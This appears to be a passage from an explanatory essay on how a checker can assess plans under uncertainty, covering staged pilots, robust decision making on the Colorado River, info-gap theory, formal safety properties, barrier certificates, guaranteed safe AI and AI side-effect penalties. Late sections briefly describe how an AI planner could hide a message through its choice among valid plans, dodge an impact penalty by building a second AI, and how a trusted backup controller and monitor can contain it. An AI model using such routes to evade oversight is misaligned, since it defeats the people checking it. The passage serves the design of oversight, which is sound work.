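A pilot can also loosen supervision in stages instead of adding sites. On October 5, 2026, Utah began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

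In the first stage, the physician can catch a mistake before it reaches a patient. In the second, mistakes reach patients, but someone reviews each decision soon afterward. In the third, most mistakes could go unreviewed. If reviewers sampled 20 prescriptions a week and one in 200 were wrong, they would see a wrong one about every ten weeks.

The number of prescriptions also limits what each stage can establish. By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious mistake would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 3%. After 500, the limit would be about 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild and stop when the patient stops using them, but not for a drug that can kill. Success with acne would also be weak evidence of how well the AI prescribes anything else.

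### What a pilot misses

Some consequences don't appear in any pilot, however well people design it:

- Delayed effects. Asbestos often causes cancer decades after people breathe it in, so a five-year trial of asbestos insulation would have found few of the deaths.
- Irreversible effects. In 1935 scientists released cane toads in a few parts of Queensland to eat beetles in the sugar cane. The toads failed to control the beetles and spread across northern Australia. A small release of something that multiplies is not really a small trial, and this is also true of mosquitoes with *Wolbachia*.
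- Global effects. Spraying a little reflective dust into the upper atmosphere could show how the particles spread, but not how cooling the whole planet would change the monsoon. There is no second Earth to compare with.
- Effects that exist only at full scale. Hiring a hundred teachers doesn't create a shortage, and one household that withdraws its savings doesn't start a bank run.

A dishonest planner can propose something that behaves well only while people are watching. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring cars in ordinary driving. A checker who suspects a planner can similarly measure sites that the planner doesn't know about and continue after the pilot has officially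 ended. These checks won't help if the planner can wait until the plan is too widespread to reverse.

### Making a plan possible to pilot

A common reply is that planners can redesign many plans to allow a trial first. The city can keep the reservoir connected, which makes a mistake easier to reverse. It can measure lead in the water, because the lead level changes long before anyone falls ill. It can also convert one self-contained town completely to look for effects that exist only at full scale, much as the French trial offered its programme to every eligible job seeker in some areas.

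Each of these changes has a drawback. Keeping two water supplies is expensive, and the French trial needed 235 areas. Waiting for results also delays the benefits. If a plan would prevent 50 illnesses a year across the city, a two-year pilot that covers a tenth of residents leaves 90 people ill whom full adoption would have protected. An early measurement can also mislead. Two drugs in a heart trial suppressed patients' irregular heartbeats, but researchers stopped giving the drugs in 1989 because they had more than doubled the death rate.

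A rough calculation can show whether a pilot is worth its cost. Suppose the river plan has an 80% chance of gaining the city $50 million and a 20% chance of losing it $150 million because of lead. Adopting the plan at once is worth $10 million on average. A $5 million pilot that always detected the problem and never raised a false alarm would increase this to $35 million, after its cost, because the city would abandon the plan whenever it was bad. A pilot that missed half of the bad cases would increase it to $20 million. But if the lead appeared only after the pilot had ended, the city would have spent $5 million without detecting the problem, and the clean result could make the city more confident in a bad plan.

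Insisting on a pilot also favours plans that are small, quick and reversible, and these aren't always the best ones. A city can't try out a dam by building half of it, because half a dam holds back no water. It can test the rock and the concrete beforehand, but it can't test the next forty years of rainfall, which will largely determine whether the dam was worth building.

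## Comparing plans across many possible futures

A pilot project can't test a dam against forty years of rain, but a computer can run a model of the dam through thousands of possible forty-year rainfall records and list the ones in which the dam fails. The checker then has to judge whether the city could tolerate those failures or change the plan to avoid them, without having to predict which record will occur.

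Analysts use this approach under deep uncertainty, when people do not know or cannot agree on the right model or probabilities. For example, a city, the farmers downstream and the state may each have a defensible forecast of the river in 2060, and each forecast may favour a different plan.

### Using a model without trusting its forecast

Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, distinguished two ways of using a computer model. When modellers know a system such as a wing well, they can combine what they know into one model and use it as a stand-in for the real thing. When they know less, they have to guess some of the details, so the model is no longer a reliable stand-in, but each run still shows what would happen if those guesses were right. In exploratory modelling, analysts run the model many times with different guesses and look for conclusions that hold across the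 runs.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from the research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes turned this idea into a method called robust decision making. For a city's water plan it would go roughly as follows:

1. List the uncertainties, meaning what the city can't control, such as rainfall, demand and the price of energy.
2. List the options, including rules for changing course later.
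3. Write the relationships into a simulation that works out what follows from each option.
4. Choose the measures of success, such as days of shortage, cost and lead at the tap. People who disagree about what matters can each add their own.
5. Run every plan in every future. Ten values for each of four uncertainties give 10,000 futures.
6. Search the results for the conditions under which the most promising plan fails.
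7. Revise the plan, add any futures that someone thinks are missing, and return to step 5.

A plan is robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Such plans are often adaptive. For example, a city might fix leaks first and build a desalination plant only if the river stays low for five years.

### Three plans in four futures

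Suppose a city has three plans, and their value depends on how much water the river carries. Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. For plan $j$ in future $f$,

$$\text{regret}(j,f)=\max_{j'}\,\text{value}(j',f)-\text{value}(j,f).$$

| Plan | High river (50%) | Slightly low (30%) | Low (15%) | Very low (5%) | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
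|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 2 | −5 | 7.75 | −5 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If the river is very low, C is the best plan, with a value of 4, so A, with a value of −5, has a regret of 9. If the river is high, A is the best plan, and C has a regret of 6. B's regret is never more than 3. B therefore has the smallest maximum regret, while A has the highest expected value and C has the best worst-case result.

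Choosing A assumes that the city accepts the probabilities and can survive the bad outcome. The probabilities don't have to be exact. If the chance of a very low river rises and the other three chances shrink in proportion, A stays ahead of B on average until the chance of a very low river reaches about 18%. Experts can therefore agree on A if their estimates of that chance range from 2% to 10%, but not if some of them estimate 40%.

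Someone who chooses C assumes that only the worst case matters. Compared with B, C gives up 3 in each of the two most likely futures to gain 1 in the least likely.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret. This rule needs no probabilities, so a one-in-a-million future counts as much as a likely one. Its choice also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose someone adds a plan D, worth 12 if the river is very low and nothing otherwise. The rule would never choose D, whose largest regret is 10. But D raises the best result for a very low river from 4 to 12, so B's largest regret becomes 9 and C's becomes 8, and the rule now chooses C. A planner who prefers C could add D just to get C chosen.

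Savage described several such faults. Lempert and colleagues therefore use regret to guide the search for better plans and leave the final choice to people, who can see in which futures they are accepting a bad outcome.

### Finding what the failures have in common

A list of thousands of failed runs is too long to read, so scenario discovery is used to find a short description of the conditions that most failures share. A common algorithm starts with a box that contains every run, with one dimension for each uncertainty. It then repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs.

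For example, suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. Keeping only the futures with low average flow might leave 400, with 190 failures. Keeping only those that also include a long drought might leave 180, with 150 failures. The plan fails in 83% of the futures in this box (its density), and the box contains 75% of all failures (its coverage). Shaving the box further would usually raise the density and lower the coverage. "Low average flow and a long drought" is easy to remember, but 50 failures lie outside the box and may have other causes.

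Analysts choose the futures for their variety, not in proportion to how likely they are, so a plan that fails in 200 of 1,000 futures doesn't necessarily have a 20% chance of failing.

*Looking Beyond Risk* (Prairie, 2021) explained why conditions can be more useful than probabilities, using the example of Lake Powell, a large reservoir on the Colorado River. The probability that the lake will fall below 3,490 feet, the lowest level at which its dam can generate power, can change a lot in a short time and depends heavily on assumptions about future flow, water use and policy. People can observe the conditions that would cause such a fall. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Spring Runoff Projections for Colorado River Basin Worsen* reported that in early 2026 the forecast of the year's inflow was about 3 million acre-feet lower than in November, equivalent to about 50 feet of lake level. (An acre-foot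 is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Any probability based on November's forecast would have been badly out of date, but the inflow needed to keep the lake above 3,490 feet would have changed much less.

### The Colorado River study and what followed

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, began studying whether the river could meet demand until 2060. They used robust decision making for much of the analysis.

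The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for dam operations, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical records and evidence of ancient climates, and others came from climate models. The analysts used a single simulation to track 12 reservoirs month by month through each future. One sign of failure was a water level below 1,000 feet above sea level in Lake Mead, the largest reservoir.

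According to scenario discovery, Arizona, California and Nevada were vulnerable under existing rules if both the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow averaged less than 13 million during at least one eight-year drought.

The analysts then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. Each year, a simulated manager checked both lakes and the last five years of river flow, and added the next most cost-effective measure when they fell below set levels. In futures where the river declined, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package designed around environmental goals cost $4.75–5.25 billion a year but protected the lake less. In many futures, no package was enough. According to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *New generation water planners confronts change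 along Colorado River*, aggressive measures could reduce the vulnerabilities by perhaps half.

The 2012 study did not itself change how the dams operate, but the states went ahead with some of the measures that looked worthwhile in most futures.

The river's flow has since stayed low. Kartha, who manages Colorado River programmes in Arizona, gives an average natural flow of 14.6 million acre-feet over 119 years but only 12.4 million over the last 25. Those 25 years must include an eight-year stretch averaging below 13 million, because three consecutive stretches averaging 13 million would total 312 million, more than the 310 million that flowed in all 25 years. So the river has met both conditions for failure. This means the analysts had identified a real danger, but it isn't a successful forecast, because nearly half of those years came before the study was published and the analysts knew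 that such conditions had already occurred.

In May 2026 Lake Mead was still about 56 feet above the study's failure level. By August Lake Mead and Lake Powell had both hit record lows, and together they held less water than at any time since before Powell began filling in 1963, according to the Interior Department (2026). Carly Jerla, who heads Reclamation's long-term planning, said in an article reposted by the blog Coyote Gulch (2025) that earlier policies "weren't robust enough".

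The Bureau of Reclamation used the same approach to prepare new rules for the dams. Its *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) judges each alternative by how often it meets its goals across a broad range of flows and by the flows in which it is likely to fail. For the final version, analysts simulated each alternative with 400 flow sequences, according to Callihan's *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* (2026).

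Myskow's *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (2026) reported in June that the states' talks were still deadlocked during the river's worst year on record. On August 21 the federal government issued rules for 2027 and 2028 within a ten-year framework, so it can revise them as conditions change. KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026) reports that the decision imposes steep cuts on California, Arizona and Nevada, and that opponents can challenge it in court. Eos reports that the final analysis had allowed for cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet in those three states, more than twice the amount chosen for the first two years. Arizona called parts of the proposal "unacceptable" and effectively threatened to sue.

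Lempert and colleagues hoped their method would help people with different expectations about the future agree on what to do first. On the Colorado River, the simulations could show the conditions in which the lakes would run low, but they could not determine who should go without water.

### What thousands of futures can leave out

The Colorado study used the same river model for all 23,508 futures. If that model underestimated evaporation, for example, it would have done so in every run. Analysts can also vary a model's structure, but Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder to automate than varying its numbers. A checker with a limited budget could ask another team to use its own model to rerun only the futures that determine the choice between two plans.

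Running more futures also can't reveal a danger that nobody put in the model, such as lead. To guard against this, the method lets everyone involved propose surprises and includes futures that seem implausible, because removing a future later is easier than noticing that one is missing. This safeguard depends on who draws up the list. If a planner offered only the first two futures in the table, A would beat B and C under all three rules. The checker should therefore choose at least some of the futures.

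Analysts also have to decide what counts as failure. If the city requires a value of at least 3, plans B and C succeed in all four futures. If it requires 4, only C succeeds in all four. If it requires 5, C fails in every future and B succeeds most often. If it requires 8, only A succeeds in any of them. A careful analyst reports results for several thresholds, so the checker can see whether the ranking depends on the choice of threshold.

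Different people may also need different thresholds. *Climate models guide billion dollar water infrastructure* describes dozens of thresholds in the Colorado study, for harm to ecosystems, crops and cities. *Defining robustness, vulnerabilities, and consequential scenarios for diverse stakeholder interests* (2020) assessed hundreds of water users in the state of Colorado separately, because water rights determine who bears the risk of a shortage. A plan that is robust for the state as a whole may still ruin a farmer whose rights come last.

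Choosing a robust plan usually means giving something up. If the probabilities in the table are right, B does 1.25 worse than A on average. Las Vegas, which takes its water from Lake Mead, has invested nearly $1.5 billion in protecting its supply against low lake levels, including an intake about 220 feet below the lake's 2015 surface. That would have been a poor investment if the lake had refilled, but it looks much better in 2026.

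Adaptive plans can reduce the cost by postponing expensive measures, provided that people recognise in time which future they are in. In a 2015 follow-up to the Colorado study, Bloom simulated a severe decline in the river and a planner who in 2012 gives that outcome a 25% chance. By 2040 the planner has ruled out a stable river but still isn't sure whether the decline is moderate or severe, so a desalination plant that takes ten years to build might come too late.

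### The dispute over info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, needs fewer runs. The checker starts from a best estimate and asks how far reality could depart from it before the plan stops meeting a requirement. If $U(\alpha)$ contains every value within a distance $\alpha$ of the estimate, the plan's robustness is

$$\hat{\alpha}=\max\{\alpha:\text{the plan meets the requirement for every }u\in U(\alpha)\}.$$

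RAND and Ben-Haim both class info-gap as a method for making decisions under deep uncertainty. Ben-Haim does so in a chapter abstract that *Review 2-2022* (2022) reproduces. A critic wrote the review, which appears on a page headed "The rise and rise of voodoo decision making".

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich argues that info-gap is unsuitable for severe uncertainty because it tests plans only near one estimate, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the best estimate of a river's flow is 100, but it could be anything from 0 to 200. Plan P works between 70 and 130, so its robustness is 30. Under plan Q, the river pumps need a flow of at least 80, but the city switches to the reservoir only when the flow drops below 75. Q fails only between 75 and 80, so its robustness is 20. Info-gap ranks P above Q, even though P works in only 30% of the range and Q works in more than 97%. Testing both plans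 across the whole range would reveal this and suggest a fix for Q, which is to switch to the reservoir at 80.

*A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* adds that the method isn't new, because it is a simple case of the worst-case rule Abraham Wald introduced decades earlier. If a plan scores $\alpha$ at every point in $U(\alpha)$ where it meets the requirement, and minus infinity wherever it doesn't, then the distance with the highest minimum score is exactly $\hat{\alpha}$.

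Defenders reply that ordinary worst-case analysis requires someone to say how bad things could get, whereas info-gap only requires the city to say what it needs. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't answer the objection that the analysis starts from a poor estimate. Info-gap is more convincing when the estimate is fairly good, as when a council asks how far construction costs could rise before a project exceeds its budget.

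### Letting AI search for plans and futures

Computers can propose plans as well as test them. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Colorado River Basin Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* describes research that used an evolutionary algorithm to design rules for Lake Mead. This kind of algorithm simulates a set of candidate rules, keeps those that do best on several goals, combines and alters them, and repeats. The search produced thousands of policies, which the researchers then simulated again under other assumptions about water supply and use. Like fresh simulation runs, this second round can expose a policy that scored well by luck, but it can't expose an error in the river model.

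Reclamation now uses AI to help test operating strategies, according to the article on Coyote Gulch. Some researchers have also reduced the computing needed, finding that they can rank Lake Mead policies accurately with fewer futures than earlier studies used, depending on the goal and the measure of robustness. But a set of futures just large enough to rank policies could easily leave out a rare combination of events that would make all of them fail.

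Language models could do some of the work of imagining surprises, which Lempert and colleagues left to people. A model can describe a hundred unusual futures in minutes, and engineers can discard the impossible ones. However, Tu and colleagues found that AI systems often make the same errors, so asking several may not reveal a danger that one has missed.

### Rejecting a plan and approving one

The method makes it much easier to reject a bad plan. Analysts may have to run 23,508 futures to find one in which a plan fails, but a checker can then confirm the failure by running that one future, just as a checker needs only the one bad starting state in the example of the suitcase with two latches.

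Knowing the conditions under which a plan fails also lets the checker ask a narrower question. A councillor who can't judge a water plan as a whole can ask a hydrologist whether the river might average less than 13 million acre-feet a year for eight years. The hydrologist doesn't need to know how to design the plan, and may be able to answer from old records, as on the Colorado.

The method helps much less with approving a plan. Lempert and colleagues say it can't prove that one strategy beats another in every possible future. They argue that a diverse enough set of futures will probably include a good approximation of the real one, so a conclusion that holds in all of them should hold in reality. But nobody can confirm that the set is diverse enough, and Lempert and colleagues noted in 2003 that there were no widely accepted standards for judging the software that generates it. The rule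 of three doesn't help either, because it assumes that futures appear in the runs as often as they would in reality. So even 10,000 runs without a failure don't put an upper limit on the plan's real chance of failing.

A checker can at least test the search on a case with a known answer. The city could disguise a plan that caused lead poisoning elsewhere and give it to the analysts with only the information available before that plan began. If they miss the problem, their failure to find one in the city's own plan is weak evidence that the city's plan is safe.

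## Checking only that a plan avoids harm

Approving a plan might take less work if the checker checked only whether it avoids harm. A councillor who can't tell whether the river will serve the city well for forty years might still be able to tell whether the plan could poison anyone or cut off the hospital. The councillor could then leave cost and convenience to the planner.

In a world model like the one for the sand castle, calculating the chance that a plan ends in disaster is the same kind of problem as calculating the chance that it succeeds, so checking only for harm doesn't make the calculation easier. It can still save work, because the checker can use rough estimates as long as they err toward overstating the harm. If the checker overestimates the lead in the water, the city may reject a good plan, but the error won't make it approve a bad one.

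### What must never happen and what must happen eventually

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced a distinction that computer scientists still use. A safety property requires that some specified bad event, such as two valves being open together, never happens. A liveness property requires that some good event, such as the program carrying out each request to switch to the river, eventually happens.

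Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact. They treat a run of a system as an endless sequence of states $\sigma$, and a property $P$ as the set of runs that satisfy it. $P$ is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } i,\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P \text{ for every continuation } \beta,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run. In words, every run that breaks the rule has a point after which nothing can put it right. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

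A safety violation therefore always occurs within a finite stretch of events, so an inspector with a complete log can point to the moment when both valves were open. No finite log can prove that a liveness property has failed, because a request that has waited ten years might still go through tomorrow.

A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. No record of events so far can show that "every home will eventually have river water" is false, but a record that runs to the end of 2030 can show that "every home will have river water by the end of 2030" is false. Most of a city's goals have deadlines, so safety in this technical sense covers much of what people ordinarily call success. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

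A violation can still take thirty years to show up, and someone has to be measuring the right thing to notice it. A log with no violations doesn't prove that there will be none the next day. To prove that, the checker needs an invariant, like the one for the valve program. A limit on probability, such as at most a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning, is neither a safety nor a liveness property, because it concerns all the possible runs together and no single log can refute it.

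The software newsletter Computer Things points out that a system satisfies every safety property if it does nothing. That holds for many programs, but a city whose reservoir is drying up could run out of water if it does nothing.

### Fencing off the unsafe states

A barrier certificate extends the idea of an invariant to quantities that change continuously. Let $x$ be the difference between the acidity of treated water and its target, in units chosen so that the water is unsafe when $x$ is 2 or more in either direction. The dosing equipment corrects the error in proportion to its size, while changes in the river push the acidity by an amount $d$:

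$$x' = -x + d,$$

where $x'$ is the rate at which $x$ changes. The water starts within 1 of the target, and the planner assumes that $d$ is never larger than 1 in either direction.

Simulations could try many patterns of pushes but never all of them. The planner instead offers the function $B = x^2 - 2$, and the checker confirms three things:

1. $B$ is negative at every permitted start. If $x$ is within 1 of zero, $B$ is at most $-1$.
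2. $B$ is positive in every unsafe state. If $x$ is 2 or more from zero, $B$ is at least 2.
3. Wherever $B$ is zero, it is falling. $B$ is zero when $x$ is about 1.41 or $-1.41$, and it changes at the rate $2xx' = -2x^2 + 2xd$. At those points $x^2$ is 2 and $xd$ is at most 1.41, so the rate is at most $-4 + 2.83 = -1.17$.

The water could become unsafe only if $B$ rose through zero, which the third condition rules out. The acidity therefore stays within the safe range forever, whatever order the pushes come in. The checker doesn't have to solve the equation or simulate anything to establish this.

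This certificate was easy to find, but a water network has hundreds of interacting quantities, so the planner may have to search through a huge number of candidate functions. *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 research plan by Ammann, describes training neural networks to serve as certificates, so that AI does the searching and a small, trusted program does the checking. Checking can also take a lot of computation, because the third condition has to hold everywhere on the boundary. The planner can sometimes help by rewriting the condition as a sum of squares, which can't be negative.

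A failed certificate doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. If pushes can reach 1.8, $x^2 - 2$ fails the third test, but $x^2 - 3.6$ passes all three.

But if the real river pushes steadily at 2.5, the acidity settles at 2.5, well inside the unsafe region. Starting from 1, it passes 2 after about 1.1 units of time. The certificate is still correct, because it only covers pushes of up to 1. Someone who knows the river has to judge whether that limit is realistic. An alarm that sounds when a push exceeds 1 would help only if operators could respond within those 1.1 units.

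### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed requiring similar evidence for what powerful AI systems do. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound that others can check. They argue that testing alone is too weak, and mention that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

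Such a proof is only as reliable as its world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate danger rather than underestimate it.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will soon be able to use formal verification to rule out the threats that matter most. Engineers used it on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs covered only the code, not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

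Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Predicting exactly how a new virus will affect someone would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of it, and scientists at Google had mapped only a millionth of a human brain. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs much sooner than with such simulations. Even with a perfect proof, the buyer would not know whether the machine they received is the one the proof describes.

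*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a safe model needs to be accurate but not exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. For the virus, one could check whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, by modelling how each one interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. If none can, the virus can't infect people, and nobody has to simulate a body. Because the model is crude, the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

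This answers the demand for exact simulation well, but it replaces "harmless" with "can't enter a human cell". A sequence that passed could still produce a toxin or infect wheat. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds considers even such biology wildly beyond current science. In a comment on the response, Hatfield-Dodds also called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build crude models that are both sound and useful.

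Part of the dispute is about what the proposal promises. Dickson describes its supporters as hoping for failure rates of zero, but Agustín Martínez Suñé, a researcher in formal verification, replied that they ask for a limit on the probability of harm. The response to critics also concedes that the approach suits well-understood systems such as power grids better than chatbots or anything that depends on individual behaviour. By that distinction, it suits a city's pumps better than its residents' reactions. One commenter asked how anyone could write a safe model of human psychology, which an advanced AI might exploit.

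The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The programme has since moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so fast that paying a team to develop specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Existing projects continue, including one that models the supply of medicines.

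ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason, so the change doesn't confirm Dickson's objections. But the large demonstrations on physical systems that could have tested those objections will now come later or from someone else. AI has become very good at writing proofs, as the work on VP ≠ VNP showed, which helps with the part of the problem that Dickson thought was most tractable. Ammann's list of unsolved problems still includes how to show outsiders that a proof belongs to a particular system.

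### Why harm can be harder to check than success

A claim that a plan is harmless covers everything that might go wrong, not just the single outcome that a claim of success usually concerns. A commenter on Dickson's post noted that a programmer can prove that a program does what it should by analysing that program. But the program might also send a series of innocent requests to somebody else's database and trigger an unknown fault. Ruling that out would require a description of every system the program might contact.

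The water plan has the same difficulty. Engineers need to know about the river, the pumps and the pipes to show that enough water reaches the taps. Showing that the water harms nobody also requires knowing about downstream wells and about dialysis clinics, whose patients can fall ill from a common water disinfectant. The list is open-ended, and planners may know little about rare events that don't affect their goals.

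A trial can miss even a harm that everyone has thought of. The United States approved the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in May 1999. The trials that regulators reviewed, in which about 5,000 patients took the drug, showed no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after extra heart attacks and strokes appeared in a 2,586-person trial of whether the drug prevented growths in the colon.

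| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

A trial needs about 3,400 patient-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. If every patient took the drug for six weeks, that would be about 30,000 patients per group. By contrast, if a painkiller relieves pain in 60% of patients and a placebo in 40%, about 100 patients per group are enough to show that it works.

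The harm was hard to detect partly because heart attacks are common anyway. A checker can use the rule of three when any failure would count against a plan, but here researchers had to compare two heart attack rates. Delay may also have made the harm harder to detect. The researchers first reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, though others disputed this. If the risk did take that long to appear, no six-week trial could have found it, however large.

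An early warning came from a trial published in 2000, in which 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group that could settle the question. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

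### Limiting what a plan can do

A checker can shorten the list of possible harms by limiting the plan's reach. If a dosing tank holds only as much chemical as the city can safely drink in a day, the software controlling it can't cause an overdose that day, so the checker can inspect the tank instead of the code. Limits on money or size are less reliable because a small action can have large effects, as the release of a few cane toads did.

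A planner that can only propose plans can still do harm by choosing among them. If 1,024 plans all meet the specification, the choice can carry 10 bits of information, which the planner could use to hide a message or to favour a plan with a side effect the specification doesn't list. The response to Dickson suggests also requiring a proof that only one solution exists, so that the planner can only supply that solution or decline to answer. This could work for some calculations, but most cities have more than one acceptable water plan.

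Reversibility shortens the forecast the checker needs. The same response describes a method in which an advanced controller runs the system while a simple, trusted one stands by. Suppose the dosing equipment in the earlier example is the backup, and an AI tries cheaper dosing. As long as the river's pushes stay within 1, the backup can bring the acidity back from anywhere below 2. A monitor therefore only has to confirm that the acidity will stay below 2 for the next two steps. If it can't, it hands control to the backup. The method doesn't help once the harm is irreversible, as when a child has already drunk the lead.

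A checker can also consider only what the plan would make worse. Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. A council would then have to prove only that the switch adds little to the existing risk, not that its water is free of every contaminant. But it would need forecasts for both the reservoir and the river, and the naproxen dispute shows how much a conclusion can depend on the comparison.

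### Measuring side effects without listing them

Some AI researchers have tried to avoid listing harms at all by penalising an AI for large changes it wasn't asked to make. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability. It asks how many situations have become harder to reach than they would have been otherwise:

$$\text{penalty}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\bigl(R_0(s)-R(s),\,0\bigr).$$

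Here $S$ is the set of possible situations, $R(s)$ is how easily the AI can now reach situation $s$, from 0 to 1, and $R_0(s)$ is how easily it could have reached it in the comparison case. Suppose a city could use the reservoir, the river, both, or a desalination plant. Dismantling the reservoir's pipeline rules out two of these four situations, using the reservoir alone and using both, so the penalty is 0.5. If the pipeline is left in place, the penalty is 0.

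Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related measure, attainable utility preservation. It compares how well the AI could pursue a set of other goals after taking an action with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing. It penalises gains as well as losses, because an AI that becomes able to do much more is also dangerous. In a simulated world of growing patterns, a penalty based on one randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects while the AI still completed its tasks.

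Both measures depend on what counts as the comparison case, and each obvious choice can go wrong.

| What the penalty compares the world with | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The world before the AI started | The AI stops other people's changes. It may keep a diner from eating sushi, because nobody can restore a meal. |
| The world if the AI had never acted | The AI undoes its own good work. It earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks as it would have done. |
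| The world if the AI stops acting now | The AI doesn't repair what it has set in motion. Having opened a door, it has no reason to close it before the wind knocks over the vase. |

Stuart Armstrong found another loophole in Turner's measure. An AI could avoid much of the penalty by building a second AI to do the work while keeping its own abilities unchanged. The measures also need a world model to work out what remains possible. If that model leaves out lead in children's blood, a plan that poisons them can get a penalty of zero. If it includes everything, most of the changes counted will be ones nobody cares about.

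### When the narrower check is cheaper

How much a checker saves depends on the harm. The water plan includes harms of very different kinds.

| Harm | Can the city set a measurable limit? | Does anyone know how strong the causes can get? | Can anyone respond in time? | Is it cheaper to check than success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure bursts a main | Yes | Yes, from the power of the pumps | Yes, a relief valve opens automatically | Yes |
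| Lead dissolves from old pipes | Yes | Only after tests on the city's own pipes | Only if tests find the lead before people drink it | Perhaps, once the pipes have been tested |
| Something nobody has thought of | No | No | Only by luck | No |

An engineer can check the risk of a burst main by comparing the strongest pump with the weakest pipe, ignoring rainfall, prices and what residents think of the taste. The city has to do the laboratory work before it can check the risk from lead, and a staged switch would limit how many people drink the water if that work is wrong. The council has nothing to compare for a harm that isn't on the list, so it again has to ask people with different knowledge what the plan might change.
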